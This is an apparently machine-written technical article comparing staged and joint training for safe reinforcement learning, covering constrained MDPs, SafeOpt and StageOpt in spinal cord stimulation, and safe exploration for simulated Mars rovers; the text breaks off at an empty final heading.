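# Learning safety before optimizing reward, or learning both at once

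## Two orders of training and the terms needed to compare them

Safe reinforcement learning trains systems to pursue a goal by trial and error while staying within limits. For example, a robot must reach its target without hitting anyone, and a chat model must help its users without helping them do harm. Engineers can train such a system in two orders. In a staged pipeline, the system first learns which behaviour is safe, or its designers certify some behaviour as safe, and the system learns to pursue the goal in a later phase. In joint optimization, the goal and the limits shape the same updates throughout training. The order can affect how much data training needs, how well the finished system performs, how often the system breaks the limits during training, and whether safety learned early lasts to the end.

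Doctors testing a new cancer drug face the same choice, since they need a dose that is both tolerable and effective. *A Bayesian adaptive design for dual‐agent phase I–II oncology trials* (Jiménez and Zheng, 2023) describes trials of both kinds. A one-stage trial estimates the chances of toxicity and benefit together, and uses both to set each new group's dose. It suits drugs whose benefit shows within a cycle or two of treatment. When benefit takes longer to appear, a two-stage trial first adjusts the dose on toxicity alone, then looks for the most effective of the tolerable doses. The paper's example combines two chemotherapy drugs, cisplatin and cabazitaxel. In stage one, doctors treat thirty patients to estimate a curve of dose pairs at which about a third of patients would suffer a serious side effect. In stage two, they give thirty more patients doses along that curve to look for the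 pair with the best response.

For this plan, Jiménez and Zheng assume that a higher dose of these drugs brings both more toxicity and more benefit, so the best acceptable dose must lie on the boundary, and mapping the boundary first does not make the answer worse. With many newer drugs, however, the benefit can level off or fall as the dose rises. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, argues that trials which look only at toxicity cannot find the best dose of such a drug, and that the search needs a joint model of both outcomes. He also criticizes the US drug regulator's draft guidance of January 2026 for still giving most of its practical detail to toxicity-only designs. The staged order has an advantage in speed, because toxicity usually shows sooner than benefit. But according to *Early phase clinical trials in oncology*, the gain depends on having found the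 true maximum tolerated dose, and a small first stage often misses it.

### Reward, cost and constraint

A comparison that runs from patients to robots to chat models needs a common vocabulary. A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each situation, or state, it gives the probability of each available action. The reward is a number that scores an action for usefulness. The cost is a separate number that scores it for harm, for example 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. A constraint is a limit on cost. Researchers usually combine these in a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, in which an agent acts step by step, each action influences the next state, and the aim is

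$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$ is the average total reward of the policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost, computed the same way, and $d$ is the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

A designer could replace the separate cost with a 100-point deduction from the reward for each collision. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that an agent may still choose the collision if it expects to gain more than 100 points elsewhere.

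The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ limits only the average cost, so individual runs can exceed $d$. If the budget is one collision per run, a robot that has no collisions in nine runs and ten in the tenth meets it exactly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) therefore distinguishes the expected-cost constraint from the stricter requirement that every step be safe, and from a chance constraint, which requires the agent to stay in safe states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$.

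*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows how these formulations are related. One of its inequalities states that the probability of entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A budget of 0.01 expected visits per run therefore keeps the chance of any visit to 1% or less. The inequality gives no protection when the budget is one expected visit per run, because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

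The distinction matters because the two orders of training tend to use different constraints. Staged methods for small problems usually require safety at every step, while joint methods mostly limit an average. Their violation counts are comparable only if both refer to the same limit.

### The staged pipeline

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the staged pipeline in a very pure form. Their agent moves across a map and does not know in advance which places are safe or where the reward lies. At every step it must stand on a state whose safety value is at least $h$. The first phase starts from a few states that the designers already know to be safe. The agent measures safety as it goes, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a smooth function from scattered noisy measurements, turns the measurements into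 an upper and a lower bound for every state. A new state $s$ qualifies as safe if some state $s'$ already in the certified safe set satisfies

$$l(s') - L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(s, s') \ge h,$$

where $l(s')$ is the lower bound at $s'$ and $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. Even if safety at $s'$ is as low as the data allow, and falls as steeply as it can on the way to $s$, the new state still clears the threshold. The agent must also have a safe way to reach $s$ and a safe way back, since a safe spot ringed by unsafe ones is a trap. Once the agent has finished expanding the set, the second phase begins, and the agent maximizes reward without leaving it. StageOpt applies the same two-phase plan to problems in which one choice does not affect the next.

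### Joint optimization

The usual joint method puts a price on cost and lets the price move. It works with the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost above the budget takes away. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safe training for teams of agents, writes out the two updates that make up each round. The policy takes a small step in the direction that raises $\mathcal{L}$ at the current price. The multiplier then moves according to

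$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Cost above the budget raises the price, and slack lowers it, though never below zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of how λ, the weight on cost, changes which action ranks first. A drone that relays mobile traffic can fly to a crowded spot at high power, hover where it is, or go to its charger. Compared with the drone's average action, these options change reward by +5.2, +2.8 and +0.7, and change the cost of delayed traffic by +1.4, +0.2 and −0.5. At $\lambda = 4$ the scores, reward minus four times cost, are −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7, so the option with the highest reward comes last. The crowded spot ranks first when λ is below 2, hovering when it is between 2 and 3, and the charger when it is above 3. The drone breaks its limit if λ is too low, and stays at the charger,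 serving nobody, if λ is too high.

Nobody knows the right value for the multiplier in advance, and most of the trouble with joint optimization comes from searching for it. While the multiplier is still rising, the policy violates the constraint. Once the policy meets the constraint, the multiplier takes time to fall, and the policy stays more cautious than it needs to be. *CSPO* (2026) links overshooting and oscillation to regions where a small change in the policy causes a large change in the constraint cost. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard scheme converges only on average. Its successive policies oscillate around the optimum, some too risky and some too cautious, and the classical guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from the whole history, which may differ considerably from the last one. Engineers can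 damp the oscillations with correction terms borrowed from industrial control, but according to the textbook, multiplier methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning.

### Designs in between

Some algorithms fit neither description well. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier and instead switches between improving reward and reducing cost. At each iteration, it estimates the current cost. If the cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, the policy takes one step toward higher reward. Otherwise, it takes one step toward lower cost and ignores reward. The switch is immediate, whereas a multiplier that has grown takes time to shrink again. CRPO is closer to joint optimization than to a staged pipeline because it can update for either safety or reward until training ends, although no single update serves both.

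Another option is to keep the two phases but end the first one early. Wachi and Sui do this with a rule called Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety (ES²), which lets the agent start optimizing reward before it has identified the whole safe set. They prove that the shortened version keeps its probabilistic guarantees on both safety and reward.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, drop the separate mapping phase. In their algorithm, GoOSE, an optimizer with no safety rules of its own proposes the next choice to try. If the choice lies in the certified safe set, the system tries it. If not, the system takes safe measurements that bear on the choice until it can certify it or finds that it can't do so at the required accuracy. In the second case, it rules the choice out and the optimizer proposes another. The system therefore measures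 safety only to decide whether it can try a choice the optimizer has proposed in pursuit of reward. Turchetta and colleagues argue that full mapping wastes effort, and they give an example in which a staged method keeps sampling the edge of the safe region although the best choice is already inside the certified part. GoOSE keeps the valuable part of the staged pipeline, which is that it never runs an uncertified choice.

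### How developers train language models

Language models are also trained in stages, mostly for reasons that have little to do with safety. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Developers can fit a reward model to those judgments and then apply reinforcement learning to its scores, or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Developers can train for safety at any of these stages, for example by including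 refusals among the answers to imitate, by marking the safer answer in a pair as better, or by adding a separate cost during reinforcement learning, as Safe RLHF does.

Preference training and reinforcement learning often include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when the stage began. With a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the objective is

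$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO builds the same trade-off into its loss. It would be a mistake to read this penalty as a safety constraint. It pulls the model back toward all of its earlier behaviour, good and bad. It also measures distance on the training prompts, so if those prompts are all mathematics problems, a change in how the model answers dangerous requests may go almost unpenalized.

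Wachi and Sui's agent cannot leave the certified set in its second phase, because the algorithm restricts every move to it. A staged pipeline for a language model has no comparable list of permitted behaviour, and a later stage of post-training changes the same weights that hold the earlier safety training.

### Four measures

The simplest comparison is the number of samples each method needs, including those used in the safety phase. A sample may be a patient, a robot run, an episode or a training example. Staged methods can waste samples in ways that are easy to miss. The original cisplatin–cabazitaxel design discarded all the data on benefit from its first thirty patients because the second stage enrolled a different group, and Jiménez and Zheng wrote their paper largely to recover that information.

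Lost optimality is the gap in reward between the best policy that is truly safe and the method's final policy. It can arise because the certified safe set is smaller than the real one, because a multiplier stayed too high, or because the optimizer stopped early. In language models, the loss of capability caused by safety training is called the safety tax. Theorists often use regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always acting optimally within the constraint.

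Violations during training need more care, because the total depends on how one adds. Müller and colleagues show that the usual theoretical totals let slack in one episode cancel a violation in another. A method that is unsafe in every second episode and overcautious in the rest can score zero. Their stricter version, written here in terms of cost, counts only the excess:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\}.$$

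Very careful driving in one episode does not repair a vehicle that hit a wall in the episode before, so the stricter total is the better measure when training takes place in the real world. In a simulator, the violations may not matter at all.

Constraint drift is the weakening of a learned constraint when later training optimizes something else. Developers can measure it by running the same safety test before and after the later training. Joint optimization guards against drift as long as the updates include the safety objective, but a jointly trained model can still drift if later training optimizes reward alone.

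### Certificates and tendencies

The word "safe" covers two very different kinds of claim in this literature. In a small decision problem, it can mean a proven guarantee. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy its algorithm runs during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. The designer chooses $\delta$ and must already have one strictly safe policy. Wachi and Sui's guarantee covers individual steps, and it assumes safe starting states, moves with predictable outcomes, and a safety function that varies smoothly. The designer must also supply a bound on how irregular that function can be, which sets the width of the confidence intervals. If the function is more irregular than the bound allows, the stated probability no longer holds.

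No comparable certificate covers the behaviour of a large language model. When developers call a model "safety-trained", they mean that training pushed it toward declining harmful requests and that it mostly declines them in tests. If a model gives no harmful answer to 1,000 test prompts drawn independently, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. That figure applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it does not cover a user who searches for a prompt that gets a harmful answer. It also applies only to the model as tested, and not to the model that results from further training.

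## Spinal cord stimulation: StageOpt against SafeOpt

Electrodes implanted over an injured spinal cord can help some paralysed people regain movement. The physician has to choose a pattern of electrodes to carry current, and a bad pattern can cause pain or set back rehabilitation. Because patients respond differently, the physician has to search for a good pattern on each patient, starting from patterns already trusted to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm for such searches that looks for more safe patterns and for the best pattern in one continuous run. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) proposed StageOpt, which first expands the set of patterns it considers safe and then looks for the best one. Both algorithms certify safety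 by the same rule, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of learning order.

### Certifying a pattern nobody has tried

Suppose a physician has tried three patterns and recorded a comfort score for each. A Gaussian process gives every untried pattern a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far off the prediction may be. Both depend on the kernel, a formula for how closely the scores of two patterns should agree, given how alike the patterns are. σ is small near a tried pattern and returns, far from all of them, to the value it had before any pattern was tried.

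The confidence interval runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ. If the predicted comfort μ is 6, σ is 0.5 and β is 2, the interval is 5 to 7. The theory requires a β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true scores for all patterns and all trials at once. After each measurement, the algorithms keep only the overlap between the old interval and the new one, so the intervals never widen.

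The algorithms use these bounds to certify untried patterns, by the same rule that Wachi and Sui later applied to maps. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast safety can change with distance. For example, if a certified pattern has a lower bound of 5, the threshold is 3 and L is 1, every pattern within a distance of 2 qualifies. If there are several safety functions, a pattern must qualify on each.

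### StageOpt's two phases

StageOpt needs a safe seed, at least one pattern the designers know is safe. Without one, no pattern would have a lower bound above the threshold, so the algorithm could not make its first trial.

In the first phase it tries only expander points. These are certified patterns at which a good measurement could certify something new. With $u(x)$ as the upper bound on safety at $x$, and $h$ as the threshold, $x$ is an expander if some uncertified pattern $x'$ satisfies

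$$u(x) - L \cdot d(x, x') \ge h.$$

A pattern deep inside the certified set is not an expander, because every pattern it could help certify is already certified. The algorithm tries the expander with the widest safety interval, updates the model, and repeats. It stops once every expander's safety interval is narrower than a tolerance ε.

The second phase runs a standard optimizer inside the certified set. At each trial it chooses the pattern with the highest upper confidence bound on utility, $\mu_f + \beta\sigma_f$. A pattern can have a high upper bound because its predicted utility is high or because its utility is uncertain. Trying it either gives a good result or lowers the bound. StageOpt also records utility during the expansion, so the optimizer starts with some utility data.

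The optimizer needs only a list of permitted patterns, so designers can replace it without changing the safety phase. They could use one that learns from comparisons, which would be useful in the clinic because a patient may find it easier to say which of two patterns worked better than to score each one.

### How SafeOpt picks its next point

SafeOpt chooses from the expanders and the potential maximizers, which are the certified patterns that could still be the best. A certified pattern is a potential maximizer if its upper bound on reward is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any certified pattern. SafeOpt tries the pattern with the widest confidence interval across both groups.

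In the 2015 version of SafeOpt, a single function served as both reward and safety, so a muscle response had to stay above a threshold and also be as strong as possible. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the algorithm to separate safety functions. This version compares the widths of all the intervals, for reward and for safety, and samples where the widest one is. Early trials fall almost entirely on the edge of the safe set, where uncertainty tends to be greatest, and later trials switch between expanding the set and locating the optimum.

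Sui, Gotovos and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, Safe-UCB, which always takes the certified point with the highest upper bound and never deliberately expands the certified set. Across 100 random functions with 100 seeds each, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value, because Safe-UCB sometimes ignored points at the edge of the set that looked poor but led to better ones. StageOpt's second phase is essentially Safe-UCB, run after a first phase that deliberately expands the set.

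### The two theorems

The theorem on expansion assumes a non-empty safe seed, measurement noise without heavy tails, and safety functions that change no faster than L. It also assumes a known bound B on each safety function's norm, a single number for how strongly the function varies relative to the kernel. B enters the width of the intervals directly:

$$\beta_t = B + \sigma_n \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

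Here $\sigma_n$ is the noise level and $\gamma_t$ measures how much information $t$ measurements can provide. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after $t^*$ trials the certified set contains everything that measurements accurate to ε could certify from the seed. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\, \gamma_{n t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\right)}{\epsilon^2},$$

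where $n$ is the number of safety functions, $C$ depends on the noise, and $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of patterns that perfect measurements could certify from the seed. The ε² appears because the width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of measurements. The count of reachable patterns covers the worst case, in which each round of measurements adds only one pattern to the set.

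The theorem on optimization needs a norm bound for the utility function too, but no Lipschitz constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second phase finds a pattern whose utility is within ζ of the best in the certified set. It does so within $Y$ trials, where $Y$ is the smallest number satisfying

$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{Y}}\left(B\sqrt{\gamma_Y} + \sigma_n\sqrt{2\gamma_Y\left(\gamma_Y + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\right)}\right) \le \zeta.$$

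These results do not show that staging takes fewer trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a bound for SafeOpt of the same form as $t^*$, and it already covers finding the optimum, whereas the bound for StageOpt has to add $Y$ to $t^*$ to cover that. Both are worst-case bounds, and the actual numbers of trials may be far lower.

The theorems also don't cover the best safe pattern overall. Neither algorithm can reach it if unsafe patterns separate it from the seed, as Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out for SafeOpt in *GoSafe*. Their method crosses such gaps on robots by trying a controller that may be unsafe and switching to a safe backup if the robot nears a failure. This seems harder to do with a painful stimulus, which may cause harm before anyone can react.

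### What a loose tolerance costs

A small example shows how ε turns into lost optimality. Let doses run from 1 to 10 in whole steps, let benefit equal the dose, and let the safety margin be 7.5 minus the dose. A dose is safe if its margin is not negative, so 7 is both the highest safe dose and the best one. The Lipschitz constant is 1 and the seed is dose 1. Measurements accurate to ε can certify dose $x$ from a lower safe dose $x'$ if

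$$(7.5 - x') - \epsilon - (x - x') \ge 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x \le 7.5 - \epsilon.$$

The guaranteed set reaches dose 6 with ε = 1 and dose 7 with ε = 0.4. The looser tolerance loses one seventh of the benefit, but the tighter one needs about (1/0.4)² = 6.25 times as many samples, ignoring β and γ, which change more slowly.

StageOpt's second phase might still certify dose 7. The published pseudocode keeps the certified set fixed during optimization, but Sui, Zhuang and colleagues remark that it could still grow. Here it would, because the optimizer would keep returning to dose 6, and enough safety measurements there would certify dose 7. This happens only because the best certified dose is next to the boundary of the certified set. If benefit peaked at dose 3, the samples used to certify doses 4 to 7 would not have helped find a better dose. Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE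 to avoid this kind of waste.

### The synthetic tests

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues compared StageOpt and SafeOpt on random functions over a square grid of 625 points. They tested three settings: one with a single safety function, one with three safety functions of differing smoothness, and one in which the algorithms learned about utility only from comparisons between successive points. For each setting, they drew 30 combinations of utility and safety functions and ran both algorithms from 10 safe seeds for 100 iterations. As a practical substitute for the theorem's ε rule, StageOpt stopped expanding when the certified set had not grown for 10 iterations, or after 80 iterations at the latest.

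StageOpt expanded the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good points sooner. The plots leave out the first 40 iterations, during which the two algorithms behaved similarly. They show reward and the size of the certified set, but not how often either algorithm made an unsafe choice.

Some of StageOpt's lead probably comes from scoring reward by the best value among the points tried so far. When optimizing, StageOpt uses an upper-confidence rule, which picks points that may have high utility. SafeOpt picks points with wide confidence intervals, and at the end recommends the point with the highest lower bound, whether or not it has tried that point. A score based on the recommended point would have suited SafeOpt better. The upper-confidence rule also doesn't require staging, since an interleaved algorithm could use it for the trials it devotes to reward.

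A larger doubt is that SafeOpt's choices depend on the scale of the functions. It compares raw interval widths, and the researchers set the amplitude of the safety functions to a tenth of the utility function's, which pushes SafeOpt toward learning about utility. For example, if the safety interval at an expander is 0.1 wide, which is a lot for a function that small, and the utility interval at a potential maximizer is 0.3 wide, SafeOpt tries the maximizer and leaves the safety boundary unresolved. Multiplying the safety scores by ten would not change the problem, but the expander's interval would then be 1.0 wide and SafeOpt would try the expander instead.

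The same mismatch affects the sample bound. SafeOpt's theorem uses one tolerance for every function. If the safety functions need an accuracy of 0.01, SafeOpt has to learn utility to 0.01 as well, even if 0.1 would be enough. By the 1/ε² rule, the tighter tolerance takes about a hundred times as many samples. StageOpt has separate tolerances, ε for safety and ζ for utility.

Berkenkamp and colleagues had already described the problem in 2016 and suggested rescaling the data or dividing each interval by the expected size of its function. The StageOpt paper reports no comparison with a rescaled SafeOpt. Its tests therefore support staging over SafeOpt with raw widths, but they don't show how much of StageOpt's advantage would remain after rescaling. Mismatched units are common in practice, as with temperature and gripping force, so a method unaffected by them saves its users a step. That convenience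 is little evidence about whether safety should be learned before reward.

### One patient, 564 trials

In the clinical test, one tetraplegic patient made 564 attempts at gripping over 10 weeks while a 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns and learned their utility from comparisons. For each pattern, the researchers searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region between trials 300 and 400. It sampled no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials the fitted utility curve passed the physician's best choice.

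The test is good evidence that StageOpt can run on a person without hurting them, and few algorithms in this literature have such evidence. It is much weaker evidence for learning safety first, because it had no SafeOpt arm. SafeOpt's results on spinal stimulation came from a model that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues fitted to 351 recorded stimulations in rats. The patient also spent between half and 70% of the trials on expansion before StageOpt's results overtook the physician's, and we don't know whether an interleaved method would have found a better pattern earlier.

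The improvement could also have come from ten weeks of gripping practice, regardless of what the electrodes did. StageOpt assumes, as its authors acknowledge, that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same throughout. The results also show the physician's choice as a fixed line, which would not show any gain from practice.

How well the result applies to other treatments depends on how large their effects are. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* describes simulations in which standard methods performed poorly when stimulation had only a small effect, as it does in most neurological and psychiatric uses. The methods sampled the edges of the parameter range too often because the model was too uncertain there.

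### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

The safety certificate depends on the confidence intervals, and practitioners rarely compute those as the theorems require. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants known to them replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2 or 3. The theoretical value tends to give intervals so wide that the algorithm cannot expand its safe set.

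They measured how the shortcut affects safety by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a function whose norm they had set to about 10. They used δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 unsafe runs.

| How the width was set | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula for β, norm bound wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula for β, correct norm | 0 |

The last row used a newer and tighter formula for β, so the guarantee need not be too cautious to use. But it does need the right norm, which a researcher knows in a simulation because she built the function. Nobody knows the norm for a patient or a robot, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical bound on it from realistic prior knowledge. Guessing a very large bound can leave the algorithm stuck at its seed. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that,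 as long as safety rests on such a bound, nobody can at present ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also points to safety violations that researchers traced to wrong values for the kernel's other settings.

Some researchers try to learn the missing quantities from data. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, fit the model on related tasks before the safe search begins. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm during the search and prove statistical guarantees for the estimate. The trials used for an estimate made during the search must already be safe, a difficulty that Fiedler and colleagues raise about the Lipschitz constant.

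Fiedler and colleagues remove the Gaussian process from the safety rule. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses only the last measurement to certify a new point. It subtracts the largest possible noise and the largest possible drop in the function's value between the two points, then checks that the result is still above the safety threshold. The kernel still guides the search, so a bad kernel makes the search less efficient but doesn't affect safety. The safety guarantee holds with certainty if the noise bound and the Lipschitz constant are right, but there is no proof that LoSBO explores the whole reachable set.

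Safety then depends entirely on L, the limit on the rate of change, and researchers disagree about whether users can specify it well enough. Fiedler and colleagues think an engineer can judge this limit. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) objects that users typically do not know the constant and that a worst-case value is usually too large to let the safe set expand at all. For similar reasons, Berkenkamp and colleagues had already dropped L from their experiments and certified a point only if its own lower bound was above the threshold. The StageOpt paper recommends the same change when L is hard to estimate, but safety then depends on the kernel again.

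The dose example shows that the original rule is sensitive to the choice of L. If the designers set L to 2 instead of 1, the certified set never gets past dose 6, even with perfect measurements. Setting L to 0.5 is much worse, because the rule then certifies an unsafe dose. Measuring dose 1 to within 1 gives a lower bound of at least 5.5, and subtracting 0.5 for each of nine steps still leaves 1.0, so the rule certifies dose 10, whose true margin is −2.5. Both algorithms would make this mistake. In its second phase, StageOpt would then move toward dose 10, because benefit rises with dose. A bad result there would not remove dose 10 from the certified set, because its certification depends on the lower bound at dose 1.

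## Mars rover simulations: when to stop learning about safety

Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to judge some of the terrain for itself. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, used elevation maps of Mars to simulate a rover that learns which ground is safe as it drives. Wachi and Sui later tested their staged pipeline in the same kind of simulation. StageOpt, the staged algorithm from the spinal cord trial, could try any electrode pattern it had certified as safe, whereas a rover can only drive from one cell of the map to the next. Learning about safety therefore requires travel as well as measurements, and the rover collects little reward in the meantime. Much of the work since 2016 concerns how early the rover can stop learning about safety without missing a much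 better route.

### Reaching a safe place and getting back

A safe state is reachable if the agent can get to it through safe states. A flat ledge surrounded by cliffs is safe to stand on, but it is not reachable if every route there crosses a cliff. A safe state is returnable if a path of safe states leads from it back to the states already certified. The bottom of a crater is not returnable if the rover can drive down the slope but cannot climb back up.

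SafeMDP, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, checks both properties. It first lists every cell that passes the safety inequality and keeps those one move from the certified set. To check the way back, it starts with the certified set, adds every listed cell from which the rover can enter that set in one move, and repeats this with the enlarged set until it can add no more cells. The rover stays out of any cell that is never added, because that cell has no safe way back.

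Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. A version that did not check whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, with no safe route to its next measurement. Another version checked for a way back but ignored slopes, so it treated the whole map as passable, drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP safely explored more than 80% of the reachable safe area in 525 iterations.

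### The pessimistic and the optimistic safe set

The pessimistic safe set is the certified safe set with both requirements added. It contains the states that are safe with high probability, reachable and returnable, and the agent may move only within it. The optimistic safe set contains every state that could still turn out to meet all three conditions. Its safety inequality uses the upper confidence bound $u(s')$ where the pessimistic one uses the lower bound $l(s')$:

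$$u(s') - L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(s, s') \ge h.$$

Suppose the threshold $h$ is 0, the measurements put the safety of one cell between 2 and 6, and safety can change by at most 1 between neighboring cells. The lower bound then certifies cells up to two away as safe, and the upper bound means that cells up to six away might still be certified. As further measurements narrow the interval, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks.

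### SNO-MDP's two phases

Wachi and Sui call their algorithm SNO-MDP, for "safe near-optimal MDP". Its first phase uses the same rules as StageOpt's to choose expander points and to decide when to stop. The rover drives to each point by the shortest certified path, measuring safety and reward on the way.

The certified set no longer changes in the second phase. As in StageOpt, the algorithm scores each choice by the upper confidence bound on its reward, but it plans the route with the highest discounted total instead of picking a single point. The planner can ignore uncertainty about safety because every cell it may use is already certified. Wachi and Sui give this as their reason for separating the phases.

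The full first phase can take a very long time. The bound on its length, $t^*$, has nearly the same form as StageOpt's, but with an extra factor equal to the number of moves between the two states that are farthest apart. This factor appears because $t^*$ here counts moves, and the rover may have to drive across the map to take a single measurement. A larger map therefore raises the bound both by adding cells and by increasing the distances between them.

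### The early-stopping test

Much of that driving may be pointless, since the rover has no use for a certified cell that it would never want to visit. ES², the early-stopping rule, tests for this during the first phase. It computes the best plan for an altered map, in which the rover may enter any cell of the optimistic safe set and the rewards are

$$r'(s) = \begin{cases} \mu_r(s) + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma_r(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is possibly safe but uncertified,} \\ \mu_r(s) - \sqrt{\alpha}\,\sigma_r(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is certified.} \end{cases}$$

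Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the predicted reward and its standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the interval. Uncertified cells get the highest reward consistent with the data and certified cells get the lowest. Exploration ends if the best plan from every certified cell stays within the certified set.

For example, suppose the best certified cell is at the edge of the certified set and yields a reward of at least 6 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth at least 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Beyond the edge are three uncertified cells that yield nothing, followed by one that might yield 8. Going there is worth at most 0.9³ × 80 ≈ 58, so exploration can stop even though a richer cell may be within reach. If there were only two empty cells, the trip could be worth 0.9² × 80 ≈ 65, and exploration would have to continue. It could still end without new safety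 data if reward measurements raised the lower bound at the edge from 6 to 7, because staying would then be worth at least 70.

Stopping preserves near-optimality because the test is biased against it. The test never overestimates a plan that stays inside the certified area or underestimates an uncertified cell, so if staying still scores higher, leaving will rarely be much better. Leaving can be somewhat better because the test also undervalues the certified cells on a route that leaves and comes back. This might make a shortcut over uncertified ground to a rich certified area look useless. The loss from such cases is at most the widest reward interval among the certified cells, divided by $1-\gamma$.

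Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the policy falls short of the best safe one by at most

$$\tilde\epsilon_V = V_{\max}\left(\Delta_g + \frac{\Sigma_{\tilde t}}{R_{\max}}\right), \qquad \Sigma_{\tilde t} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{C_r\,\alpha_{\tilde t}\,\Gamma^r_{\tilde t}}{\tilde t}},$$

on all but $\tilde t$ time steps, where $\tilde t$ is the step at which exploration stops. $\Delta_g$ is the permitted probability of a safety failure, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible discounted total. The term $\Sigma$, in which $\Gamma^r$ measures how much information the reward measurements can provide, covers what the rover has yet to learn about rewards. It shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a stop after 100 steps comes with a much looser guarantee than a stop after 10,000. The bound for full exploration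 has the same form, with $t^*$ in place of $\tilde t$.

ES² treats every possibly safe cell as if it were safe, so the rover can keep exploring because of a high-reward cell that is almost certainly a cliff. The practical variant, P-ES², multiplies the value of moving into a cell by the probability that the cell is safe. This loses ES²'s proof of near-optimality, because the rover may stop before checking a cell that is unlikely to be safe but would have been the best one. Neither rule affects safety, because the rover moves only through cells certified as safe.

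P-ES² also discounts uncertain cells more than the probabilities justify, because it applies the probability at every step, even when the rover stays put. A cell that yields 8 per step and has a 90% chance of being safe should be worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, but the formula gives about 38. The variant therefore stops learning about safety sooner than it would if it calculated the odds correctly.

### Reward on the Martian map

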